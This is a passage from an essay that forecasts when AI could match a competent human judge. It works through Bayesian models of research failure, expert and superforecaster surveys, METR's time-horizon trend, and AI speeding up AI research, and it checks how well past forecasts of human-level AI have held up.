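Here e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718, and e^(−ht) is the chance that t years pass without success if the machine will eventually be built. The table shows the results for three sets of assumptions.

| Years from the start | p = 10%, h = 2% | p = 10%, h = 0.2% | p = 50%, h = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 2% | 9% |
| 50 | 57% | 9% | 32% |
| 200 | 88% | 30% | 49% |
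| 1,000 | 90% | 78% | 50% |
| No limit | 90% | 90% | 50% |

With p at 10 per cent and h at 2 per cent, someone can consistently think that the machine probably won't arrive within ten years but probably will within 200. Cutting h to 0.2 per cent would delay the machine greatly, but the probability that it has arrived would still approach 90 per cent over time, because that limit depends only on p.

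Allowing a great deal of time makes it very likely that the machine will have arrived by then, if it ever arrives, but gives the optimist no reason to believe that p, the probability that it never arrives, is small. That requires separate evidence. Someone who considers only physical impossibility will set p too low, because it also has to cover every other way the machine might never arrive, including extinction, a permanent ban and loss of interest.

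### What seventy years without success shows

AI researchers usually date their field from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so they have worked for about 70 years without building the machine. Suppose that p was 10 per cent at the start and h was 2 per cent. If the machine was never coming, 70 years without it were certain. If it was coming, the chance of waiting this long was e^(−1.4), or about 25 per cent. Bayes's rule, which revises a probability in light of evidence, gives the new value of p:

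0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.247) = 0.31

Seventy years of failure therefore raise p, the probability that success never comes, from 10 per cent to about 31 per cent, and lower the chance of success within the next ten years from 16 per cent to about 12 per cent. Eventual success is still more likely than not, at about 69 per cent.

Past failure is also evidence about h. Suppose we first thought h was equally likely to be 5 per cent or 0.5 per cent, an average of 2.75 per cent. After 70 years without success, the lower rate is far more likely, and the average falls to about 0.7 per cent. The same effect appears in research on how long AI systems can work before they fail. Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), proposed that the hazard rate for failure is constant during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that mixing tasks with different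 constant rates makes the overall rate appear to fall. A long run of failure can therefore push back the expected date of a machine judge without making success impossible.

However, *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes how a failed search can also make the next attempt more promising. Suppose there is an even chance that the bakery kept the tricycle's brake records, and if it did, they are equally likely to be in any of ten boxes. Each box then has a 5 per cent chance of holding them. After Mrs Pell's lawyer has searched five boxes without finding them, the chance that the records are in the boxes at all has fallen from 50 to 33 per cent, but the chance that they are in the next box has risen to nearly 7 per cent. Research works like this if there are a limited number of approaches to try and each failure rules one out.

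In 2011, a contributor to the forum thread *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?* asked when years without advanced AI should start to lower the estimate for the next decade. With a constant hazard rate and some chance that advanced AI will never arrive, the estimate should start falling in the first year. In the ten-box search, by contrast, the chance of success in the next box keeps rising until the boxes run out.

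A constant hazard rate is a poor model for AI mainly because research effort has not been the same every year. Computers in the 1960s were far less powerful than today's, and few people worked on AI. Suppose instead that the hazard rate grows with research effort, that effort has grown by 10 per cent a year, and that the rate has only now reached 2 per cent. The last ten years would then account for about 61 per cent of all the effort so far. Seventy years of failure would raise p only from 10 to about 12 per cent, because so little work was done in most of those years. If the growth continued, the chance of success in the next ten years would be about 26 per cent, more than double the figure with a constant rate.

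Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, developed a fuller model of this kind in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He starts from Laplace's rule of succession, under which the chance of success on the next trial, after n failures and no successes, is 1 ÷ (n + 2). If each year is a trial, the chance after 70 failures is 1 in 72. But the rule assumes an even chance of success on the first trial, which would have been absurd for AI in 1956, so Davidson lets the starting chance be lower. If it was 1 in 300, it would be 1 in 370 after 70 failures, so a long record of failure changes the estimate little when the starting chance is low.

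Davidson also counts trials by the amount of research or computing instead of by years. His *Report on semi-informative priors* gives a central estimate of about 8 per cent for the chance of AGI by 2036, or from 1 to 18 per cent under other plausible assumptions. It puts the chance by 2100 at 20 per cent, with a range from 5 to 35. By AGI he means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, gives the central dates from Davidson's framework as mid-century, or as early as the 2030s when the model accounts for growing computing power. Those dates do not fit a 20 per cent chance by 2100, so they may come from other settings of the model. The large gap shows that the results depend heavily on what counts as a trial.

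One commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of Davidson's model, called the model useless because a "first trial" has no clear meaning. This is a fair criticism of the exact figures, since nobody can say whether a year of work on chess programs counts as an attempt to build an AI judge. The model is still useful because it shows that anyone who cites 70 years of failure must assume something about how much trying those years involved.

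Progress in AI is also evidence. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), an economic model of how people might save in anticipation of advanced AI, assumes that households learn only from time passing without the invention. It suggests as an extension that they could also learn from the breakthroughs they see. Lawyers can already do this, because they know that newer models apply settled law much more reliably than older ones, even though the machine itself does not exist.

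### What could stop the work

Progress in a field does not always lead to the product people expected. Engineers built Concorde, but it failed because it cost too much to run, and no airline has flown passengers faster than sound since it retired in 2003. A machine judge could likewise be built but might never be widely adopted. Nuclear fusion is a better warning against assuming that one will be built at all, because researchers have worked on fusion power since the 1950s and made real progress, but no fusion plant sells electricity yet.

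An optimist can reply that fusion companies have little to sell until the whole system works, whereas AI developers can sell each partial improvement and use the money to fund the next. *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, an article in the lawyers' magazine Advocate, describes a Westlaw product meant to produce a full research memo on a legal question within minutes. But partial products could also weaken the reasons to go further. *Not a Robot Judge* (Giacalone, 2026) argues that AI is changing how legal systems operate around people, not simply replacing those people. If drafting and research tools cleared most of the backlog, courts might have little reason to pay for a system that could question Mrs Pell. The optimist's best answer is that courts need not pay for it. Businesses want AI that can deal with documents, rules and upset customers, and a machine judge could come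 from that work.

Money and energy are more certain limits on growth. If the largest training run cost $1 billion and the price tripled every year, after eleven years it would cost about $177 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. Spending can't keep growing at that rate, and new electricity supply takes years to build. When growth slows, the hazard rate may stop rising and could fall. But better chips and training methods let developers do more with the same money, and as long as some progress continues, slower growth would change the date rather than the long-run probability.

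A lack of data may limit AI more in finding facts than in understanding law. LLMs can learn from a huge number of published judgments, but a judgment records what the court found, which may be wrong. Alschner observes that legally relevant data, unlike traffic data, is often incomplete, unavailable or unobservable. An AI that writes code can run it to check whether it works, but nobody can rerun the afternoon in Mrs Pell's lane to check a finding of fact. Developers could stage accidents, film them and train a system on the witnesses' accounts. This would be slow and expensive, and people who know they are in an experiment may lie differently from people who could lose their jobs. But a human judge learns to assess witnesses from far fewer examples than an LLM needs to learn language, so better learning methods might reduce the number of examples an AI needs.

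The sceptics Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) combine such obstacles into one calculation in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They break the development of AGI into necessary steps in software, hardware and politics, estimate the chance of each step given that the earlier ones succeed, and multiply these chances to reach 0.4 per cent. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, so a machine that outperformed every judge but cost more than a judge would not count.

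Multiplying the chances of each step is a useful check on optimism, because several things must go well together, but the result is very sensitive to small changes in those chances. Ten steps with a 58 per cent chance each give 0.4 per cent, while ten at 90 per cent give 35 per cent. The method can also understate the probability by leaving out alternative routes. If two independent approaches each had a 40 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 64 per cent. Someone could also accept a low probability by 2043 and still expect the machine by 2300.

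People could also decide not to build a general AI. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human, and many countries prohibit attempts. Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) attribute American courts' slow and fragmented approach to AI partly to concern for due process and to early experience with tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend. Such caution delays adoption but does not stop developers from building a general AI. Only restraint on research would do that, and it would have to last everywhere and indefinitely to make it much more likely that general AI is never built. Many more people stand to profit from general AI than from human cloning, so a worldwide ban would be harder to maintain.

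Forecasters often set catastrophe aside. The expert survey *Future progress in artificial intelligence* asked respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Such a forecast leaves out one reason the machine might never be built. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance each year of a catastrophe that permanently ends AI research, in addition to the 10 per cent chance that the machine will never be built for other reasons. With h at 2 per cent, the long-run probability of success falls from 90 to about 86 per cent. With h at 0.2 per cent, it falls to 60 per cent, because the slower project is exposed to the danger for much longer. A long delay therefore makes eventual success less likely.

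### Whether anything could prove it wrong

The prediction that no machine will match a good judge within ten years can be checked in ten years, but waiting can't refute the prediction that one eventually will, because its defender can always ask for more time. Ebrahimi Afrouzi comes close to this complaint when he rejects the claim that "in some future" AI can be capable of anything. He says that futurists can simply stipulate an artificial judge with proper reasons for its decisions, but that such a machine would have nothing to do with computers or data as we know them, and we might as well discuss omnipotent magical creatures.

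The optimist can answer that a single working machine would prove "eventually". It would also refute "never", which no amount of waiting could prove. Evidence can still count against a claim without refuting it, as when 70 years of failure raised p from 10 to 31 per cent. A sound proof that no machine could do the work would refute "eventually" at once, and several philosophers and scientists have tried to supply one.

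These replies defend the position of an optimist who is willing to revise p, but not of one who treats every failure as a delay. Someone who says that AI judges are only a matter of time should be able to name results that would lower their confidence. They might predict that within fifteen years a system will beat experienced judges at working out what happened in staged disputes. If this prediction and similar ones about concealed emotions and new legal questions all failed, they would have to give "never" a higher probability, or at least expect a much later date.

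The legal singularity is harder to test in this way. Markou reads it as a programme for redesigning institutions, "not a prediction". If so, it should be judged as a proposal, and its failure to arrive by 2050 would not count against it. Markou rejects the proposal because he thinks a system of continuous prediction, without the slow process of argument and revision, would no longer be law. His objection does not depend on when such a system becomes possible.

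### Does "not near" still hold?

In 2018 it was easy to be sceptical, because no program could write a persuasive legal argument. Even Volokh allowed a year later that one might never do so. Davis argued in 2018 that judges sometimes have to reason morally and that AI could not yet do this. Most of the abilities a trial requires were missing, so it hardly mattered whether anyone could combine them.

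That argument mostly no longer holds. Besides the car-accident experiment and the Stanford comparison, there is some evidence from advocacy. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) describes how the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave Claude Opus 4 the briefs and main precedents from a case he had recently argued in the US Supreme Court, then asked it the justices' actual questions. Many of the answers sounded plausible, and he claimed that a robot lawyer would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate. But Claude sometimes missed the point of a question, and Unikowsky, who had won the case, was not judging the answers blind. Claude's training data may also have included discussions of the case.

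Some legal scholars now take the possibility of much more capable systems seriously enough to plan for them. Kolt (2026) writes in *Superintelligence and Law* that the prospect of AI that generally outperforms people "will transform the legal order as we know it". This planning is not evidence that such AI is close.

A sceptic in 2026 has to make more specific objections. Models still miss most hidden emotions, treat honest hesitation as lying, and weigh rules against justice much less than people do. Professors at Maryland saw no improvement in models' law-exam answers over a year. Most importantly, nobody has shown a system conducting a whole contested trial, with live witnesses and known facts, as well as a competent judge. The separate abilities could all improve without working together. A system might read Mrs Pell's fear correctly when asked about it, but fail to consider it when assessing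 her evidence about the bell.

These faults are good reasons to deny that the machine exists now. They are weaker reasons to deny any prospect of it within ten years, because at least one of them would have to last that long, and developers have overcome some earlier ones quickly. But fast progress on settled law does not show that progress on witnesses will be as fast. A sceptic can reasonably expect the machine to take more than ten years, but the evidence no longer supports much confidence in that.

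## What dates do current forecasts give?

Published dates for AGI range from 2026 to 2116. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, and they also mean different things by AGI. Many of the machines they have in mind could not judge Mrs Pell's claim. If an automated programmer arrived in 2028, we would still know little about when a machine could choose between the florist's account and the loader's.

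### What experts and forecasting panels expect

The definition of AGI closest to a machine judge comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The paper reports a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost up to five times as much as the human labour.

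Judges, barristers and therapists all have mainly non-physical jobs, so this machine would need to know the law, establish facts and understand people. It would also need skills Mrs Pell has no use for, such as accountancy, and it would have to be better than nine judges in ten, when she only needs a competent one. A machine judge could therefore exist years before AGI in this sense. But a system could also meet the definition while failing at a tenth of a judge's tasks, which might include judging whether a frightened witness is honest. A footnote words the threshold differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, so panelists may not all have pictured the same machine.

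The panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the year they expected this if it happened. The median expert put the chance at 80 per cent and the year at 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date does not mean that experts see an even chance of AGI by 2050, because it leaves out the 20 per cent chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Including that chance gives

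P(AGI by 2050) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(by 2050, if before 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

The same calculation gives about 20 per cent by 2039 and 60 per cent by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent. That would be in about 2057 if the conditional chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065.

These figures are only approximate, because multiplying two medians does not generally give the median of the products. Suppose three panelists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95, 80 and 50 per cent, and the chance that it comes by 2050, assuming it comes before 2100, at 30, 90 and 50 per cent. The two medians are 80 and 50 per cent, which multiply to 40 per cent. But multiplying each panelist's two answers gives a chance of AGI by 2050 of 28.5, 72 and 25 per cent, so the true median is 28.5 per cent. To get an exact figure, the institute would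 have to multiply each panelist's answers before taking the median.

In 2023, a larger survey asked AI researchers when two events would happen. AI Impacts, the research group behind it, defines the first, high-level machine intelligence, as AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second, full automation of labour, is when machines could do the same for any occupation. Both would include a judge's work. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives a 50 per cent chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116, if science continues undisrupted. An occupation consists of tasks, so the 69-year gap is probably due in large part to how the survey framed the questions. The survey also predates every model in the car-accident experiment.

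Other surveys use looser definitions and get earlier dates. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026, and 22.3 per cent of them thought AGI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Another 24.3 per cent expected it within two years, and 3.9 per cent thought it impossible. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. That range need not include assessing witnesses, so someone could consistently say that AGI exists and that no machine could try Mrs Pell's claim.

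Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has two questions on when general AI will arrive. On 26 July 2026, its question list showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The weaker system has to do well on a language puzzle and a school maths exam, learn an old video game, and pass a text-only Turing test, in which people try to tell it from a human. The stronger one has to pass a longer Turing test with images and sound, answer exam questions in many subjects, write programs, and control a robot that assembles a model car. Judging a court case doesn't require that robot skill, and neither system has to work out what happened from conflicting testimony.

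### The AI Futures Project and the laboratories

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts several milestones on the way to AGI. One is the automated coder, an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved director Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, so capable that a company would be willing to dismiss all its human researchers too.

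In November 2026 the group shortened its forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect the superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", which would outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, will arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

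Top-expert-dominating AI would be able to do a judge's work but might not be allowed to. Kokotajlo thinks judging could survive as a human job because the law protects it, according to Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*.

Leaders of AI laboratories also give early dates. Demis Hassabis, who defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, now expects it by about 2028 or 2029. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that in December 2025 he put it five to ten years away. In April he listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning among the problems researchers still had to solve. A judge needs all three, for example to notice on the last day of a trial that a witness has contradicted an answer given on the first day.

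Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes Claude, projected AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" in two to three years. He said this in January 2025, so the forecast runs to January 2028. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thinks people may look back on September 2026 as about the time AGI was created. He was launching his company's GPT-6 Astra at the time. The model did very well on a puzzle benchmark, but the benchmark's organisers do not regard the result as proof of AGI.

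OpenAI also aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a target it restated in a September 2026 post about research acceleration. A target is weaker evidence than a forecast because a company may set it partly to motivate staff or attract investors.

The table shows which of these machines would need a judge's abilities. "Emotion" here means recognising and inferring feelings, because none of the definitions requires a machine to feel anything.

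| Machine | Date | Law | Fact-finding | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Better and cheaper than people at every task | 2047 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Better and cheaper than people in every occupation | 2116 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Metaculus's weakly general AI | August 2028 | No | No | No |
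| Metaculus's first general AI system | October 2032 | Exam questions | No | No |
| Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, April 2026) | No | No | No |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | No | No | No |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's automated AI researcher | March 2028 (target) | No | No | No |
| Hassabis's AGI | 2028–2029 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

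Different definitions cannot explain all of the disagreement. Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as demanding a standard as the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI, yet Lifland and colleagues think it may well arrive before 2028. The institute's experts give its AGI only about a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2039. They answered six months earlier and did not have to assume that nobody slows the work down, but those differences seem too small to account for a gap of more than a decade. The AI Futures Project relies heavily on extending recent trends and on AI speeding up its own development, so its dates depend on whether both continue and apply to work like judging.

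### How to measure a time horizon

The best-known trend comes from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring a model by its 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gave the same tasks to models.

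METR plots each model's results as a curve that falls as tasks get longer. One way to write it is

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50 per cent horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of METR's researchers, cites a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The model succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people that long, though it might need only minutes to do them.

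A court would want a system to succeed much more than half the time. METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours in May 2026, but an 80 per cent horizon of only 3 hours and 6 minutes. If we take the first figure as exactly 16 hours, β is about 0.84, and the same curve gives a 99 per cent horizon of about four minutes. We can't trust the curve that far from the middle, partly because a few faulty tasks would lower even a perfect model's score. The calculation still illustrates how a system can succeed at some very long tasks and make mistakes on short ones.

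METR first found that horizons doubled about every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January 2026 figures, puts the later rate at about tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error took up a sizable share of computing budgets. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), does not seem to show a slowdown yet. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, which is again about tenfold a year.

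A working year is about 2,000 hours, 50 times as long as a 40-hour working week, so going from week-long to year-long tasks takes about 5.6 doublings. If the trend continues at 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach year-long tasks in about 20 months, in the summer of 2028. At the old rate of seven months, they would do so in early 2030.

The institute's experts again gave a later median forecast than superforecasters, 2030 rather than 2028, for eight-hour software tasks at 80 per cent success. If the 80 per cent horizon doubled every 3.6 months from the Mythos figure of about three hours, it would reach eight hours in about five months.

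### The limits of the task suite

METR can only measure horizons reliably if some of its tasks are too hard for the model. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. If a model completes nearly every task, the results fit a horizon of 20 hours about as well as one of 100 hours.

Longer tasks are expensive to add because somebody has to do them first to time them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. METR's November update includes tasks that it estimated would take people much longer. Estimating the times is cheaper than paying people to do the tasks, but any error in the estimates changes the horizon.

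It is also unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The AI Futures Project acknowledged this weakness in August 2026 and added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much faster AI makes their programmers. For the second, Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were working at twice their normal speed, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to 20 times normal speed. The gain therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date in the spring of 2028. The group was encouraged that all three methods gave similar dates. However, the same few people chose the numbers for all three, and the methods predict only when AI will be able to program.

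### From software to a courtroom

Suppose a human judge would need three working days, or about 24 hours, to hear Mrs Pell's case and write the judgment. That is well within a time horizon of a working week, but nobody has shown that a machine could do it. The kind of work is a bigger obstacle than its length. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share METR's graph to argue that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers, although the benchmark measures software engineering.

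Software suits AI training because a computer can often check the answer, whereas no program can check whether the rider rang his bell. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that faster progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where correctness is easy to check, and warned that the acceleration may be less general than its measures suggest.

Even within software, the type of task matters a great deal. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 models would have a 50 per cent horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90 per cent reliability, it predicted a horizon more like hours or days on the same tasks.

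For its update, METR also tested work that depends on judgment, and the models did worse. In one task the models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another they scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Scoring arguments is closer to a judge's work than debugging is, because the judge has to decide which side's reading of the by-law is stronger. But it is only a small part of a trial, and a law-trained system might do better on legal arguments than on philosophical ones.

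Horizons also look shorter on real work than on tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents completed its researchers' tasks without help. From March to October 2026, success rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code to run finished models.

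If we fit METR's curve to these figures, taking the middle of each range, the 50 per cent horizon is about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The October figure is about one-eighteenth of the working week in METR's update, and the doubling time is about five months instead of 3.6. This comparison is rough because each month has only two data points and OpenAI's tasks differ from METR's in other ways besides realism.

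The technology writer Ramez Naam is sceptical. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that data from OpenAI and Google show real work to be much messier than the benchmarks, and that the gap is widening. He is right that a model's score on tidy tasks overstates what it can do in an office. But a horizon eighteen times shorter is only about four doublings behind. If OpenAI's figures kept doubling every five months, the horizon on real research tasks would reach a working week in less than two years. The gap is therefore a reason to add years, but probably not decades, to a forecast for AI research.

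Nobody can yet do even this calculation confidently for judging. Measuring a horizon for trials would require staged disputes of different lengths, from a ten-minute quarrel over a parking space to a fraud case lasting weeks. Experienced judges would also have to try them all for comparison. If two judges each tried 50 three-day cases, they would spend 2,400 hours in total, and any witnesses would have to be paid as well. By repeating the measurements, researchers could see whether a system's horizon was growing as fast on trials as on software.

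### AI that speeds up AI research

The main argument for very early dates is that progress could accelerate. If AI does part of AI research, better models arrive sooner and then do more of the research that follows. An AI that could program and run experiments might therefore help to invent a machine judge sooner, even if it knew nothing about witnesses.

AI can bring these dates much closer by speeding up research. Suppose a machine judge is ten years away at the historical pace of progress. If research now goes twice as fast and stays at that speed, it will take five years. If research starts at twice the historical pace and its speed doubles every year, it will take a little over two. Forecasters therefore disagree about dates largely because they disagree about how much AI already speeds up research and whether that effect will grow.

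METR published the most direct evidence on 5 November 2026, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in previous years, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and METR guessed that help from AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times faster. Three months earlier, they had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4 per cent, even in their most aggressive forecast.

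They then extended several trends to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. A straight-line projection of models' research taste (their skill at choosing which experiments to run) gave the second half of 2027. A projection based on Anthropic staff's estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to simulations that matched the 1.7 figure, gave a median of February 2027. These results support each other less than they seem to, because most rely on information from one company.

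Outsiders also can't check the most important part of that information. Anthropic removed key evidence from the published version of METR's report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the AI commentator Zvi, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. The doubled pace was also measured on well-specified tests, so it may be a poor guide to progress on work that is hard to check.

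Even people who find the report convincing disagree about how much to change their forecasts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than half, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. A small error in estimating how fast acceleration is growing can move the date by years.

The evidence from OpenAI fits a partial speed-up better than a runaway one. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI assessed GPT-6.2 Astra as its first released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. But OpenAI still describes humans as central to its research, and in October unaided agents failed more than half of its two-to-four-hour tasks. If people must step in at every stage that agents cannot do, those stages will increasingly set the pace. For example, if agents did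 80 per cent of a project's work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would go only five times faster. That limit disappears only when AI can do the remaining work too.

Cost could also cause delays. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, 62 per cent more than in September, and the top tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth. A company may find this worthwhile when one discovery improves a product used by millions, but a court would have to pay for every case separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition would also exclude a system that cost more than five times as much as a judge.

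A superhuman AI researcher would also still have to build a system that can judge. In the AI Futures Project's August update, Eli Lifland guessed that a shortage of data would lengthen forecasts somewhat, at least where developers could not fully rely on AI-generated data. They probably could not rely on it fully for evidence about witnesses. An automated researcher could write thousands of invented trials overnight, but a system trained on them would learn from an AI's guesses about how frightened people talk. A faster researcher would still need about as much time to stage incidents and question real witnesses, unless it found a way to learn from far fewer of them.

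## How far can such forecasts be trusted?

People have forecast human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of the predicted dates have passed, so we can check them. Early forecasters mostly expected progress to come sooner than it did, but in recent years AI has more often done things earlier than experts expected.

### The early optimists

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, made the best-known mistaken forecast. In a 1960 essay, reprinted in *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965), he wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", which would include trying Mrs Pell's claim.

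Simon's line is less rash in context, as Muehlhauser shows in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016). Simon distinguished what machines could do from what would be economical to have them do. He expected people to keep the jobs where they had the greatest comparative advantage, such as handling things on rough ground, solving some problems that have no set procedure, and serving people face to face. In *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, Langlois (2002) thinks the predictions in Simon's essay have held up remarkably well. Simon was badly wrong about when machines would be capable of the work, but much more accurate about how people and machines would divide it.

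Simon had also said in 1957 that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1962 that machines would surpass people in about 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date sixteen years later, to 1994, give or take ten years.

Muehlhauser warns that people exaggerate this optimism. In 1970 Life magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he denied saying it. A 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would reach the adult human level. About 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent later. If the answers in the middle group were evenly spread, the median date was about 2014, which was too early, but by much less than Simon's date.

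The first writers on AI and law were more careful. In *Some Speculation About Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning* (1970), the computer scientist Buchanan and the lawyer Headrick gave no date. They proposed research into whether programs could do parts of a lawyer's reasoning, such as finding analogies and resolving conflicts between rules. They thought it "premature to state categorically" that computers would ever help with legal reasoning. They said such a system might come to nothing through neglect or might transform legal practice, and that anyone who picked an outcome in 1970 would be relying on prejudice, hope or fear.

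They were more certain about method, claiming that nobody could build an intelligent system for lawyers unless lawyers could first explain how they worked. This was wrong, because LLMs learned from what lawyers had written, without anyone listing the rules. Even cautious forecasters can go wrong by assuming that a future machine will work like the ones they know.

In *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?*, D'Amato (1977) described a thought experiment that also gave no date. He assumed that the law gave a definite answer in every case. Someone would type the facts into a computer, which would return a positive number if the plaintiff won, a negative number if the defendant won, and a number near zero if the case was close. The computer would calculate this number by multiple regression, a statistical method, comparing the new facts with those of cases that plaintiffs had won and lost.

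D'Amato thought people would still have to find the facts, because he could not envisage a computer that could tell what had really happened. He wanted to begin with procedure and choice of law, where he thought mistakes would do little harm, and he did not foresee computers judging many cases on the merits. Nearly fifty years later, GPT-5 did very well on a choice-of-law problem about a road accident, similar to the example D'Amato had worked through. He deserves some credit for the order in which he expected machines to take on legal work, but he did not predict when they would do so.

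### The doubters

In November 2018, Axios' *Can judging be automated?* described the AI of the day as "woefully unprepared" to judge cases, which was a fair assessment. Two months later, Volokh described legal analysis by AI as still in its infancy, and he thought a program might never write a complex persuasive argument. By 2026, law professors preferred AI models' answers to their colleagues' in most of Stanford's blind comparisons.

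Anyone who took the weakness of AI in 2018 as a guide to the next ten years was wrong. Volokh avoided this mistake by calling any forecast highly uncertain. Sunstein (2001), in *Of Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning*, had also accepted that computers might soon overcome the limits he described.

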